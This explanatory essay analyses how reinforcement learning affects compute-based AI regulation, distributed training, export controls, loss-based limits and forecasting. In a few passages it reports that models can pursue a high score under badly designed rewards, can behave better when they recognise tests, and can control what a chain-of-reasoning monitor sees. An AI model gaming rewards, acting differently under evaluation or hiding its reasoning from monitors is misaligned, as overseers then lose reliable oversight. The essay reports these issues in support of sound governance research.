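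Pluralis trained its model to answer biomedical questions by searching research papers. The Macs were in Paris, Zurich, Dublin and Toronto, and a single data-centre chip updated the weights. A typical update was 82 megabytes, compared with 9 gigabytes for the full model. Machines could join or leave during the run. Miahi found no sign that the slow connections had hurt training. But the 29% is the starting model's score, and without a matching run inside a data centre, it is hard to know whether the model could have done better than 63%.

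All four runs were far below frontier scale. Composer 2 has about a trillion parameters, over 30 times as many as the largest of these models. The gap in compute is wider. Pluralis's run trained on about 114,000 rollouts, counting repeats. If these had about 1,000 tokens each and the model has a billion active parameters, the run used around 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for DeepSeek R1's RL training.

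The hardware would also be difficult to scale up. Keeping one training chip busy took 13 or 14 Macs. At that ratio, the 768 training chips in Microsoft AI's largest job would need more than 10,000 Macs, even for a model small enough to fit on a single Mac.

### What frontier developers do

The best evidence from a large run comes from Cursor, which reports that its training job for Composer 2 used GPUs in three regions, with generators in the United States and Europe. After each update, the training cluster uploaded the changes in the weights to shared online storage. Each generator cluster downloaded the changes and rebuilt the weights, without any direct connection to the training cluster. The changes came to a few gigabytes for the trillion-parameter model, which scored close to the leading coding models of early 2026.

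Fireworks AI, which ran the generators, gives a larger figure in *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think*. In its example, the average update is 20.3 gibibytes for a 1,024-gibibyte model. Including the full copies that the system sends from time to time, total traffic fell by 94% over 50 updates. Fireworks AI sells this service and has an interest in making it look easy, but Cursor's own account supports the main point that distributed RL works for a very large model over ordinary cloud storage.

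ByteDance uses TensorHub, its system for sending weights, in production. Ye and colleagues describe spare generator capacity in a second data centre as a production scenario, but their published test of that scenario used only 24 chips. The test doesn't show how much of ByteDance's RL runs across sites.

Other developers run the two jobs on separate chips but keep them close together. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes trainers and generators on physically separate groups of chips that share a very fast connection, so that weights go straight from chip to chip. Outsiders therefore can't conclude that a company's generators are far from its trainers just because the two are separate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published no comparable account of where their generators run.

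### Why most of the compute may stay in large sites

Each island has to hold the whole model. A 500-gigabyte model would just fit on Apple's largest desktop computer, which Kryś and colleagues say has up to 512 gigabytes of memory, leaving almost no room for the rollouts in progress. ECHO's software can split a model across several machines, but they then have to exchange data for every token. Miahi estimates that Pluralis's systems could reach idle consumer hardware drawing about 8 gigawatts, as much as several of the largest planned data centres. Most of that hardware has too little memory to be useful on its own for a frontier model.

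Contributors could also copy the weights. Miahi lists this as an unsolved problem for Pluralis, because every Mac holds the complete model. Copying matters little if anyone can already download the model, but a company that keeps its weights secret is unlikely to send them to strangers. Decentralised RL is therefore much more plausible for open models than for the most advanced commercial ones. Distributed RL carries less of this risk, though the company must secure each additional site.

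Companies keep building very large campuses. Epoch AI's examples include a site in Wyoming that starts at 1.8 gigawatts and could grow to 10. A campus built for pre-training or for serving customers can also run RL, so its owner can avoid coordinating several sites. But these campuses are weaker evidence for centralized RL than they appear, because the same companies also run chips elsewhere to serve their users. If some of those chips are idle at times, using them to generate RL training data may cost very little.

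Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz made a broader argument in Transformer, that the dozen or so companies with enough capacity for a frontier model matter more than where they put their chips. Almost no one else can afford to build that capacity, so a government could track these companies' chip purchases. Cloud providers also know which customers rent large amounts of compute, and they could share that information to catch someone who split a run between providers.

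RL weakens the article's other point, that the cables between secret sites would be hard to hide. A site that receives 20 gigabytes every ten minutes needs less than 0.3 gigabits per second on average, which an ordinary business connection can supply. The point about ownership still holds, because a run that needs 100,000 chips needs just as many when they are spread across ten sites. Kryś and colleagues agree that the largest companies will probably keep their lead, since those companies can adopt any method that helps smaller rivals.

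The ownership argument is strongest for runs that need enormous amounts of compute, and not all RL does. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours for R1's RL, which 1,000 chips could supply in about six days. Many more than a dozen organisations can rent that much, and those that start from an open base model don't have to pay for pre-training. Cursor's generators ran on another company's service, so the list of owners would not have shown who was training the model. Whether developers own or rent their compute also affects how well monitoring rules would work.

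### What a forecast would need

As long as the trainers stay at one large site, the share of training compute outside it is

outside share = r · g · d

where r is RL's share of training compute, g is generation's share of RL compute, and d is the share of generation that takes place elsewhere. Suppose RL is half of training and half of all generation moves to other sites. If a forecaster counts chips and uses Microsoft AI's ratio, g is 0.84 and the outside share is 21%. In FLOP, g is 0.25 and the share is only 6%. Even if all generation moved, the share would be 42% of the chips or 12.5% of the FLOP. A forecast therefore has to specify which of the two it counts.

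There is no public value of r for the largest laboratories. Values of g exist for a few runs, but g rises when developers discard more rollouts or use models to grade them. The value of d is the least certain because it depends mostly on choices companies have not disclosed. To predict it, a forecaster would need to know how much cheaper spare capacity is than capacity at the main site, how many updates old the weights used for rollouts can be in a frontier recipe, and how much security each company wants for its weights. It would also help to know whether training still changes few weights when developers use newer optimisers.

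The formula no longer applies if the trainers are also spread across sites, because they would then have to exchange corrections, as in pre-training. For a model with 32 billion parameters, each full set of corrections takes up 128 gigabytes, and nearly all the values are nonzero, so sending only the changes saves much less. DiLoCo and similar methods might reduce that traffic enough, but in the large runs with published details, the trainers have been close together.

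A developer could settle the value of d for its own runs by publishing the chip-hours it used at each site. Cursor has come closest, listing the regions it used for Composer 2 but not how much of the work it ran in each.

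## What the uncertainty does to rules based on compute

If RL adds more ability per FLOP than regulators assumed, dangerous models will need less compute than expected, and a rule based on compute will miss more of them. If RL adds less, developers will use a lot of compute for modest gains, and the rule will burden more developers whose models pose little danger. The harm from either error also depends on what the rule counts, which differs between training thresholds, data-centre monitoring, export controls and limits on capability.

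### What counts towards the European threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

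In the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission asks developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The annex doesn't name RL, but RL updates the weights, and any compute that directly contributes to such updates counts.

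If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10, it has to include the compute for all 100. By the same reasoning, the compute for rollouts almost certainly counts too, including rollouts the training system discards.

This can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. The table uses the earlier example of a model that has 100 billion active parameters, was pre-trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and attempts a million problems 16 times each.

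| Tokens per attempt | Total, counting only the updates (FLOP) | Total, counting generation too (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 9.2 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^24 |
| 100,000 | 9.96 × 10^24 | 1.03 × 10^25 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 |

In the middle row, the model is below the threshold if the developer leaves out generation and above it otherwise. The annex's standard formula, 6 FLOP per parameter per training token, leaves out generation. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, and the two totals differ by much less than that, so a careful developer could report a number on either side of the threshold.

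Developers may instead multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the average utilisation. This is harder for RL than for pre-training because utilisation varies so much in RL. Ten million GPU-hours on H100 chips come to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP at 5% utilisation and 7.1 × 10^24 at 20%. A developer can measure its own utilisation, but an inspector who has only the chip-hours can't tell which total is right.

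### RL that a developer can leave out

The annex also lists compute that developers need not include, including failed experiments and the training of reward models. It does not list running a reward model to score rollouts, so that compute probably counts under the general rule.

The most important exclusion for RL covers distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The developer must count the compute used to generate those outputs, unless the data are public, but not the compute used to train the "parent" model. Under a plain reading, a developer that trains specialist models with RL and then trains a single model on their outputs, as Microsoft AI did, could leave most of its RL out of the count.

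The Commission made this rule because many models are trained partly on text generated by other models, and a developer often can't know how much compute those other models used. This reason doesn't apply when one company trains both the final model and the models that generated its training text, and RL makes that arrangement more common.

According to the European Commission, a separate rule applies to companies that modify someone else's model. They take on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and then they have to document only the modification. Cursor's additional training for Composer 2.5 may have used more than five times the original model's training compute, so it could easily meet that test. But a company could give an open base model several times DeepSeek's 3.75% share of RL, greatly improve its reasoning,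 and still not count as a provider.

The one-third rule is therefore safe only if RL needs a lot of compute to add a dangerous skill. The Commission can still designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, but only after someone has noticed what the model can do.

### California's threshold, and the models below it

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total explicitly includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, but the definition doesn't address synthetic data. If the earlier assumption about its base model is right, Composer 2.5 used up to about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP in total, which would put it above the European threshold and below California's.

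Disclosures in December 2026 showed that much of the frontier is below California's threshold too. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them considerably less. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some of these models had pushed the frontier of AI capabilities.

The figure apparently includes RL. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports that McCandlish confirmed this on social media. If so, counting RL more carefully would not bring these models above the threshold. Another user pointed out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Anthropic has not published figures for individual models.

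McCandlish attributes much of the recent AI progress to better algorithms rather than more compute, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* from IT之家. Better RL recipes are part of this, but no public figures separate their effect from that of better pre-training. McCandlish said that a 10^26 FLOP threshold can miss capable models, and that relying on it alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

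Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Anthropic deserves some credit for proposing a rule that would cover more of its own models, though outsiders can't check whether it is more efficient.

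Other companies want the opposite change. Euronews (2025) reported that CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, criticised the Commission for missing a chance to raise the "outdated" European threshold. Training budgets have grown, so raising the threshold would make sense if the aim is to cover only the very largest runs. But Anthropic's disclosure is strong evidence against raising it if the aim is to cover models with dangerous abilities.

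### Ability that users buy after training

Even a perfect count of training compute leaves out the compute used when people run the model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers how regulation would have to change if most gains came from inference, and distinguishes inference after release from inference during training.

For inference after release, Ord suggests this rule of thumb:

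effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If a model was trained with 10^24 FLOP and a user runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the formula adds 2.8 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so the model performs like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Making a model trained with 10^25 FLOP perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP takes about 27 times the usual inference compute. Few people could afford that for every task, but many could for one important task.

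Ord acknowledges that models often stop improving well before they have used that much compute. But a short RL stage may add almost nothing to total training compute and still make it worthwhile to use a large amount of compute on inference later.

Regulators could add inference to the count, though Ord sees a serious problem with this. Thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, but the amount of inference depends on the user, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Ord instead suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from a lot of inference. That would cover many reasoning models, but regulators would have to decide how much a model must benefit for the lower threshold to apply.

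Some consequences may help regulators. If a capable model needs 100 times more inference per task, its developer can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips, so the model's immediate effect is smaller. Stolen weights are also worth less to a thief who can't afford to run them. Ord thinks the first human-level systems might cost more than human workers, which would give researchers and governments some time to study them before they spread.

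The second possibility is that developers use inference mainly during training. A model could think for a long time to produce excellent solutions, and the next model could learn from them. If the solutions only supply more text for pre-training, growth in pre-training compute resumes and thresholds work much as before. But developers could also repeat the process many times, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. That system searched through thousands of moves to play better than its network could without search, trained the network to predict the results of the search, and searched again with the improved network.

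With a language model, the European count would depend on how the developer carried out the repetitions. The compute would add up if each round continued from the previous round's weights. But if each round trained a new model on the previous one's outputs, the exclusion for parent models would let the developer leave out most of the earlier training. The two methods could produce equally capable models.

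### The case for a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds usually argue that the thresholds only have to identify which models need closer examination. Capability tests then determine how much those models need to be restricted. Ord grants that thresholds let governments concentrate on a few potentially dangerous systems without regulating most of the others. A developer can also estimate compute before training begins, which it can't do for a model's dangerous abilities.

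EU law already works roughly this way. A developer above 10^25 FLOP may argue that its model is not as capable as the most advanced ones, and if the Commission agrees, the extra obligations no longer apply. The Commission can also apply these obligations to a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must adjust the threshold when technology changes.

When a compute threshold determines which models must be tested, missing a dangerous model is worse than catching a harmless one. Nobody has to test the dangerous model if it falls below the threshold, whereas catching a harmless one only means that its developer pays for tests and paperwork. Uncertainty about how RL scales is therefore a reason to set the threshold low and rely more on the tests, provided the first round of tests is cheap.

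Lowering the threshold helps for only a limited time. If developers need a third of the previous year's compute to reach the same ability, a tenfold reduction offsets about two years of this progress. Regulators also have to repeat the tests after each large RL stage, because a test of the base model would reveal little about the finished one. Tillman's work on long inference suggests that a model that fails a test with little inference compute might pass with much more.

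Several proposals in the US Congress depend on similar choices. According to a December 2026 article in Transformer, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, while the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow. All three proposals, including Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would let the government block dangerous models. A definition of "advanced" that used only training compute would have the same weakness as California's threshold, and a limit on the growth of capabilities requires a way to measure them.

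### Monitoring large data centres

Proposals to monitor data centres assume that a dangerous training run needs so many chips in one place that its owner can't hide them. Researchers who examined whether distributed training weakens this assumption recommend requiring owners of large amounts of compute to register it.

The number of chips matters as well as their location. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 52,000 H100 chips for 90 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 5,200, or roughly one in 4,000 of the world's supply by Epoch AI's count. Inspectors looking for the smaller run would have to cover many more sites, including ordinary commercial ones. RL is somewhat easier to notice than its FLOP total would imply, because at 10% utilisation the same number of FLOP takes two and a half times as many chip-hours as at 25%.

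Inspectors also have to work out what the chips are doing. A cluster that generates rollouts does much the same work as one that answers customers' questions, so inspectors can learn little about its purpose from its size and electricity use. Ord expected large-scale inference to make it harder for governments to track frontier models through the biggest data centres. Monitoring may miss an RL run that needs little compute. The chips for a larger run will be visible, but inspectors will need the operator's records to tell training from serving customers.

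Anthropic's disclosure made this more urgent for people planning international agreements. backslashN cites Plan A, a proposal under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP, unmonitored clusters may become dangerous sooner than the plan assumed. One person replied that secret projects would be easier and a pause could not last as long. Another replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, which may be more than most current Claude models used. The second person is right that "most" is too vague to settle the matter, but a plan that relies on monitoring needs a margin for this uncertainty.

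### Export controls on training and inference chips

Some export controls restrict chips for training more than chips for inference. The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, covered chips that combined high speed with very fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower connections. A limit on connection speed mainly hinders pre-training and the trainers in an RL run, since generators don't have to communicate with one another between updates.

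In 2023 the United States dropped the connection test and relied mainly on processing speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has only about 15% of the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic but about 20% more memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves in and out of memory). It takes almost seven H20s to match one H100 at updating weights. But a single H20 can come close to an H100 or even beat it at generating text, which often depends more on memory bandwidth, although arithmetic speed matters more when a chip works on many rollouts at once.

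Generating rollouts is inference, so chips sold for inference can do most of the computation in an RL run. At Microsoft AI's ratio of generators to trainers, a country that could buy unlimited inference chips would need only 16% of the chips in the run to be restricted ones, plus whatever restricted chips it needed for pre-training.

Supporters of separate treatment can reply that pre-training still needs the restricted chips, and that RL is of little use without a good base model. This argument is reasonable while such models are scarce. It is weaker when companies can download strong open models, as Cursor could with Kimi K2.5, and weaker still for Chinese companies that have already trained their own.

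If RL scales better than expected, a lenient export rule for inference chips lets other countries buy much of the hardware behind recent progress. If it scales worse, the rule does less harm, because the next large gain still requires restricted chips. But inference chips also let a country run more copies of its existing models and have them think longer, so a government that exports them can't assume they will be used only commercially.

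### OpenAI's case for a limit on perplexity

All the rules so far are based on compute, which becomes a worse guide to a model's ability as algorithms improve. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed measuring pre-training loss instead. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for instance by developing a successor to the monitors that read a model's written chain of reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit.

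Pachocki's main reason is that loss has remained informative as models went from barely writing a paragraph to solving open problems in mathematics, while researchers have had to replace benchmarks once models solved them. Loss also reflects better algorithms, which a compute threshold does not account for. For this reason, a METR employee, quoted by Mowshowitz and speaking in a personal capacity, called loss a much better basis for limits than compute.

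Pachocki is most worried about AI improving pre-training itself. OpenAI started to produce groundbreaking mathematics when it began using a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of discoveries in pre-training could come as early as 2027 and move too fast for alignment and monitoring work to keep up. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. At the rate METR fitted to OpenAI's recent models, loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months.

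Different companies would need a common scale. A model that splits text into longer tokens has more to predict at each step, so its loss per token is higher. The AI head of Microsoft, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring the loss per byte of text:

bits per byte = 1.44 × loss per token / average bytes per token

A model with a loss of 0.8 and an average of four bytes per token predicts text as well as one with a loss of 0.6 and three bytes per token, since both score 0.29 bits per byte. Microsoft has shown that direct comparison is possible, reporting a loss of 0.819 for its base model on OpenAI's test data with OpenAI's tokens. A public standard would also need test data that nobody had trained on.

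The lowest possible loss is also unknown. If it is 0.60 on OpenAI's data, going from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the avoidable loss, but if it is 0.68, the same step removes five-sixths. Pachocki concedes that small improvements near this minimum may bring large gains in ability, so the limits would have to be closer together as models improved.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, but his main objection to using it as a limit is that it misses the gains from RL. Pachocki concedes this weakness. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

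Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure. Pachocki argues that loss has remained a reliable measure through years of effort by many research teams, but those teams were trying to lower it. A company facing a limit would want its loss to look higher, and making a model look worse is much easier than improving it.

A limit on pre-training would also encourage companies to do more RL. Kaplan considers this dangerous because badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score or other unintended goals. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with more pre-training behaved better, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The comparison covers only four models, though, and Kaplan warns that some may have behaved better because they recognised the tests. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights another objection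 from Anthropic, that companies could spend the waiting period finding better ways to train.

Kaplan suggests combining several measures instead: benchmark scores taken after all training, such as the ECI, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, records of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors working inside companies, and a delay before a company uses a new frontier model to build the next one. These cover RL because they apply to the finished model or to the company as a whole. The benchmarks still have the weakness Pachocki described.

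Kaplan concedes part of OpenAI's case, acknowledging that models with more pre-training can do more reasoning internally, where a monitor can't read it. A limit on loss targets gains of this kind. Gains from longer written reasoning at the same loss are at least partly visible to a monitor, although Kaplan notes that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

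The effect of a limit on loss depends on how far RL can improve a model once its loss is fixed. RL produced large gains between GPT-4o and o3, but OpenAI was starting from very little RL. If frontier models follow the log-linear pattern of the chess experiments, a limit on loss would still slow progress substantially after companies had made the gains that take little compute. If RL can keep adding new skills with little compute, the limit would mostly change how companies make progress. Nobody has published the frontier experiments that would decide between these possibilities.

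The two positions are closer than they appear, since Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". A limit on loss could be combined with a limit on RL compute or on the finished model's test scores, and each would cover part of what the other misses.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead limit how much of a company's total compute goes into improving AI capabilities. Such a limit would not depend on how the company divided its effort between pre-training and RL. But regulators would have to classify each project, and companies would have an incentive to mislabel capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield would therefore rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier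 labs* proposes publishing how companies allocate their compute, which could provide a basis for such a limit.

### Pausing RL directly

A developer can also restrict RL itself. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its RL training, Axios reported. Compute thresholds and limits on pre-training loss are not designed to trigger such a pause, because a model's behaviour can become worrying during RL without much change in compute or pre-training loss.

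Anthropic later delayed the other stage. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company had planned to start pre-training its next flagship in November but put this off until January, a delay of six weeks or more, so that it could strengthen its safeguards first. Smaller research projects continued. Because companies can pause one stage and continue the other, a government trying to verify a pause would need to know which kinds of training had stopped.

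OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a trigger that doesn't require a scaling law. During RL, the company tracks how often its monitoring flags misaligned behaviour, and uses this rate when deciding whether to continue or modify the training. A regulator could apply a similar test without knowing how much the next tenfold increase in RL compute would improve the model. The regulator would need access to the company's training records, and the test's reliability would depend on the quality of the monitoring.

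## How forecasters can reason when training dynamics are poorly understood

OpenAI can decide whether to pause an RL run by watching how the model behaves. Most other rules depend on a forecast of how much compute RL will use and how capable models will be when the rule takes effect. Several people published such forecasts in 2025, but they are hard to score because other things changed afterwards as well as RL. Pre-training began to improve quickly again, and the laboratories started to use AI heavily in their own research.

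### Forecasts from 2025 and what followed

In May 2025 Epoch AI expected the growth of RL compute to slow, perhaps within a year, and thought that progress in reasoning models might slow with it. We can't tell from the published figures whether compute growth did slow. We also can't say whether the forecast about progress was right. Anthropic's models improved faster in 2026 than before, which seems to count against it, but Epoch AI had allowed that better data or algorithms might keep progress going.

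Ord was more definite. In November 2025 he thought that another 10- or 100-fold increase in RL compute would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". Fast AI progress alone doesn't refute this, because the progress could come from sources other than RL compute. Testing the claim would require knowing how much RL compute the leading companies have added since then and how much it improved their models' abilities.

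Ord's background assumption was less accurate. He wrote that pre-training scaling had stalled, which left longer reasoning as the remaining way to turn compute into performance. A few months later, OpenAI's pre-training loss began to fall much faster. Someone who accepted both this assumption and his arithmetic about RL would have forecast slow progress in 2026, and would have been wrong even if the arithmetic was right.

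The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, erred in both directions. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027. It has since revised its dates several times.

| Date | The group's published view |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Main milestones about three years later than in the scenario, with superintelligence in 2034 |
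| February 2026 | Progress so far at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace |
| Spring 2026 | Median date for fully automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates slightly earlier again |
| November 2026 | AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers likely in 2027 |

The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reports the first revision. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, adds that its real forecasts were already later than 2027 when the scenario came out. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports the February self-assessment. The spring dates are Kokotajlo's own and come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group deserves credit for publishing its revisions, but within a year its forecasts moved about three years later and then about as much earlier, which shows how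 strongly they depend on the latest few months of data.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

The group's November revision was mainly a response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic's scores on its internal version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, they judge that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

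The estimate depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's methods, and 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. There is therefore much better evidence for a doubling at Anthropic than across the industry.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. But these estimates don't show how much of the acceleration came from scaling up RL. RL compute can grow many times over from a small base while total training compute hardly changes, and a better RL recipe counts as research progress whether people or AI systems devised it. METR saw Anthropic's internal figures on RL, but Anthropic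 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The result also applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR cautions that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. RL most easily improves performance on gradable tasks, so it would explain a speed-up confined to them at least as well as AI doing research would.

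Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

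That is useful evidence that heavy use of AI programming tools doesn't automatically double a laboratory's progress. It doesn't refute METR's estimate, because Anthropic may have had stronger internal models or used them differently. Google's executives also sounded more excited than its report. *2027*, a newsletter post by The Random Archivist, quotes co-founder Sergey Brin as saying that month that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) Chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors two weeks later that AI was already speeding up training and releases.

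### Extrapolating outcomes

The simplest method is to plot the capabilities of finished models over time and extend the trend, without modeling the training process. A forecaster might use the ECI or METR's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes at a stated success rate. This method assumes that whatever caused the trend will continue, or that something with an equal effect will replace it.

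This has worked fairly well, and it suits a field where the causes are hard to separate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures. For three of them, the best fit was one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. The fourth, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. Developers began using more RL, more inference compute and long written reasoning within the same few months, so we can't tell from the steeper lines which of these mattered.

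Extrapolating a trend doesn't show when it will end. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, found that time horizons were doubling every 3.5 months, or growing about tenfold a year. It argued that at least one of three things must be true: models top out on the benchmarks without becoming generally as capable as people, the trend slows sharply in 2026 or 2027, or general human-level AI arrives in the late 2020s. To choose among these, a forecaster has to consider what is causing the trend. The analysis attributes much of the progress to companies buying more chips, and suggests that they can't keep increasing their purchases at this rate for more than a few years.

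In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam objects that the lines measure the wrong thing. He used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, models managed tasks of about nine minutes at Google. At OpenAI they managed about 16 minutes, after he adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Time horizons estimated from ECI scores were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

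Part of this gap arises because METR's task lengths are the times that a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. Even divided by ten, the estimates are still three to four times too long.

Naam finds that the gap between the benchmark and real work is widening. OpenAI's real tasks lengthened much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts, so a forecaster can't correct for the gap with a fixed delay. If the gap were constant, that delay would be about 18 months, because a 33-fold difference is about five doublings and each doubling takes 3.5 months.

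The workplace figures cover only four months at one company, and its staff chose which tasks to hand over. Even so, Naam's objection is strong enough that forecasters should choose a measure that suits the danger they are forecasting. Breaking into a computer system is a well-specified task, since the attacker knows when it has worked, so a benchmark may be a good guide to how well AI can do it. The workplace figures are probably a better guide to how well AI can run a research project with vague goals.

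### Modelling the inputs

A forecaster can instead model what goes into progress, which at least makes the assumptions visible. A common approach combines everything into "effective compute":

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Software efficiency measures how much more each FLOP achieves because of better algorithms. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) uses this formula to work out what METR's doubling would imply. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

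If AI doubles overall progress while training compute grows as before, software has to supply all the extra growth. If software previously supplied half of the growth in effective compute, it must now supply one and a half times the old total, so it has to grow three times as fast. If it previously supplied two-thirds, it has to grow two and a half times as fast. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties.

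Better software comes from researchers and from compute for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally:

rate of software progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raised this to perhaps ten times, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times as productive.

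Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed this reasoning and then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. In Cotra's formula, doubling experiment compute halves the extra labour needed, from 4–9 times to 2–4.5 times.

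He also thinks a large labour figure is implausible. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep using frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a speed-up of about 1.3 times. That probably understates AI's total contribution, because the question measured only the improvement over GPT-5.2, which was already a useful assistant. The true figure could easily lie between 1.3 and 12, which is too wide a range for a confident forecast.

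The formula has no separate term for RL. The AI Futures Project also uses effective compute, and estimates from time horizons how much an automated programmer would require. Models of this kind count RL compute as training compute and a better RL recipe as a software improvement, which can mislead forecasters when RL grows much faster than pre-training.

Ord roughly estimates that a millionfold increase in RL is worth a hundredfold increase in pre-training. At that rate, each tenfold increase in RL would be worth about a 2.2-fold increase in pre-training.

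| RL compute, relative to pre-training | Growth in total training compute | Gain in effective compute | Apparent change in software efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09 times | 2.2 times | Doubles |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 times | 2.2 times | Falls by about 60% |

The algorithms did not change in either row. In the first, the forecaster would see software efficiency appear to double, when the gain came from a small amount of RL compute. Extending that trend, the forecaster would expect the second step to multiply effective compute by 11, but it would multiply it by only 2.2.

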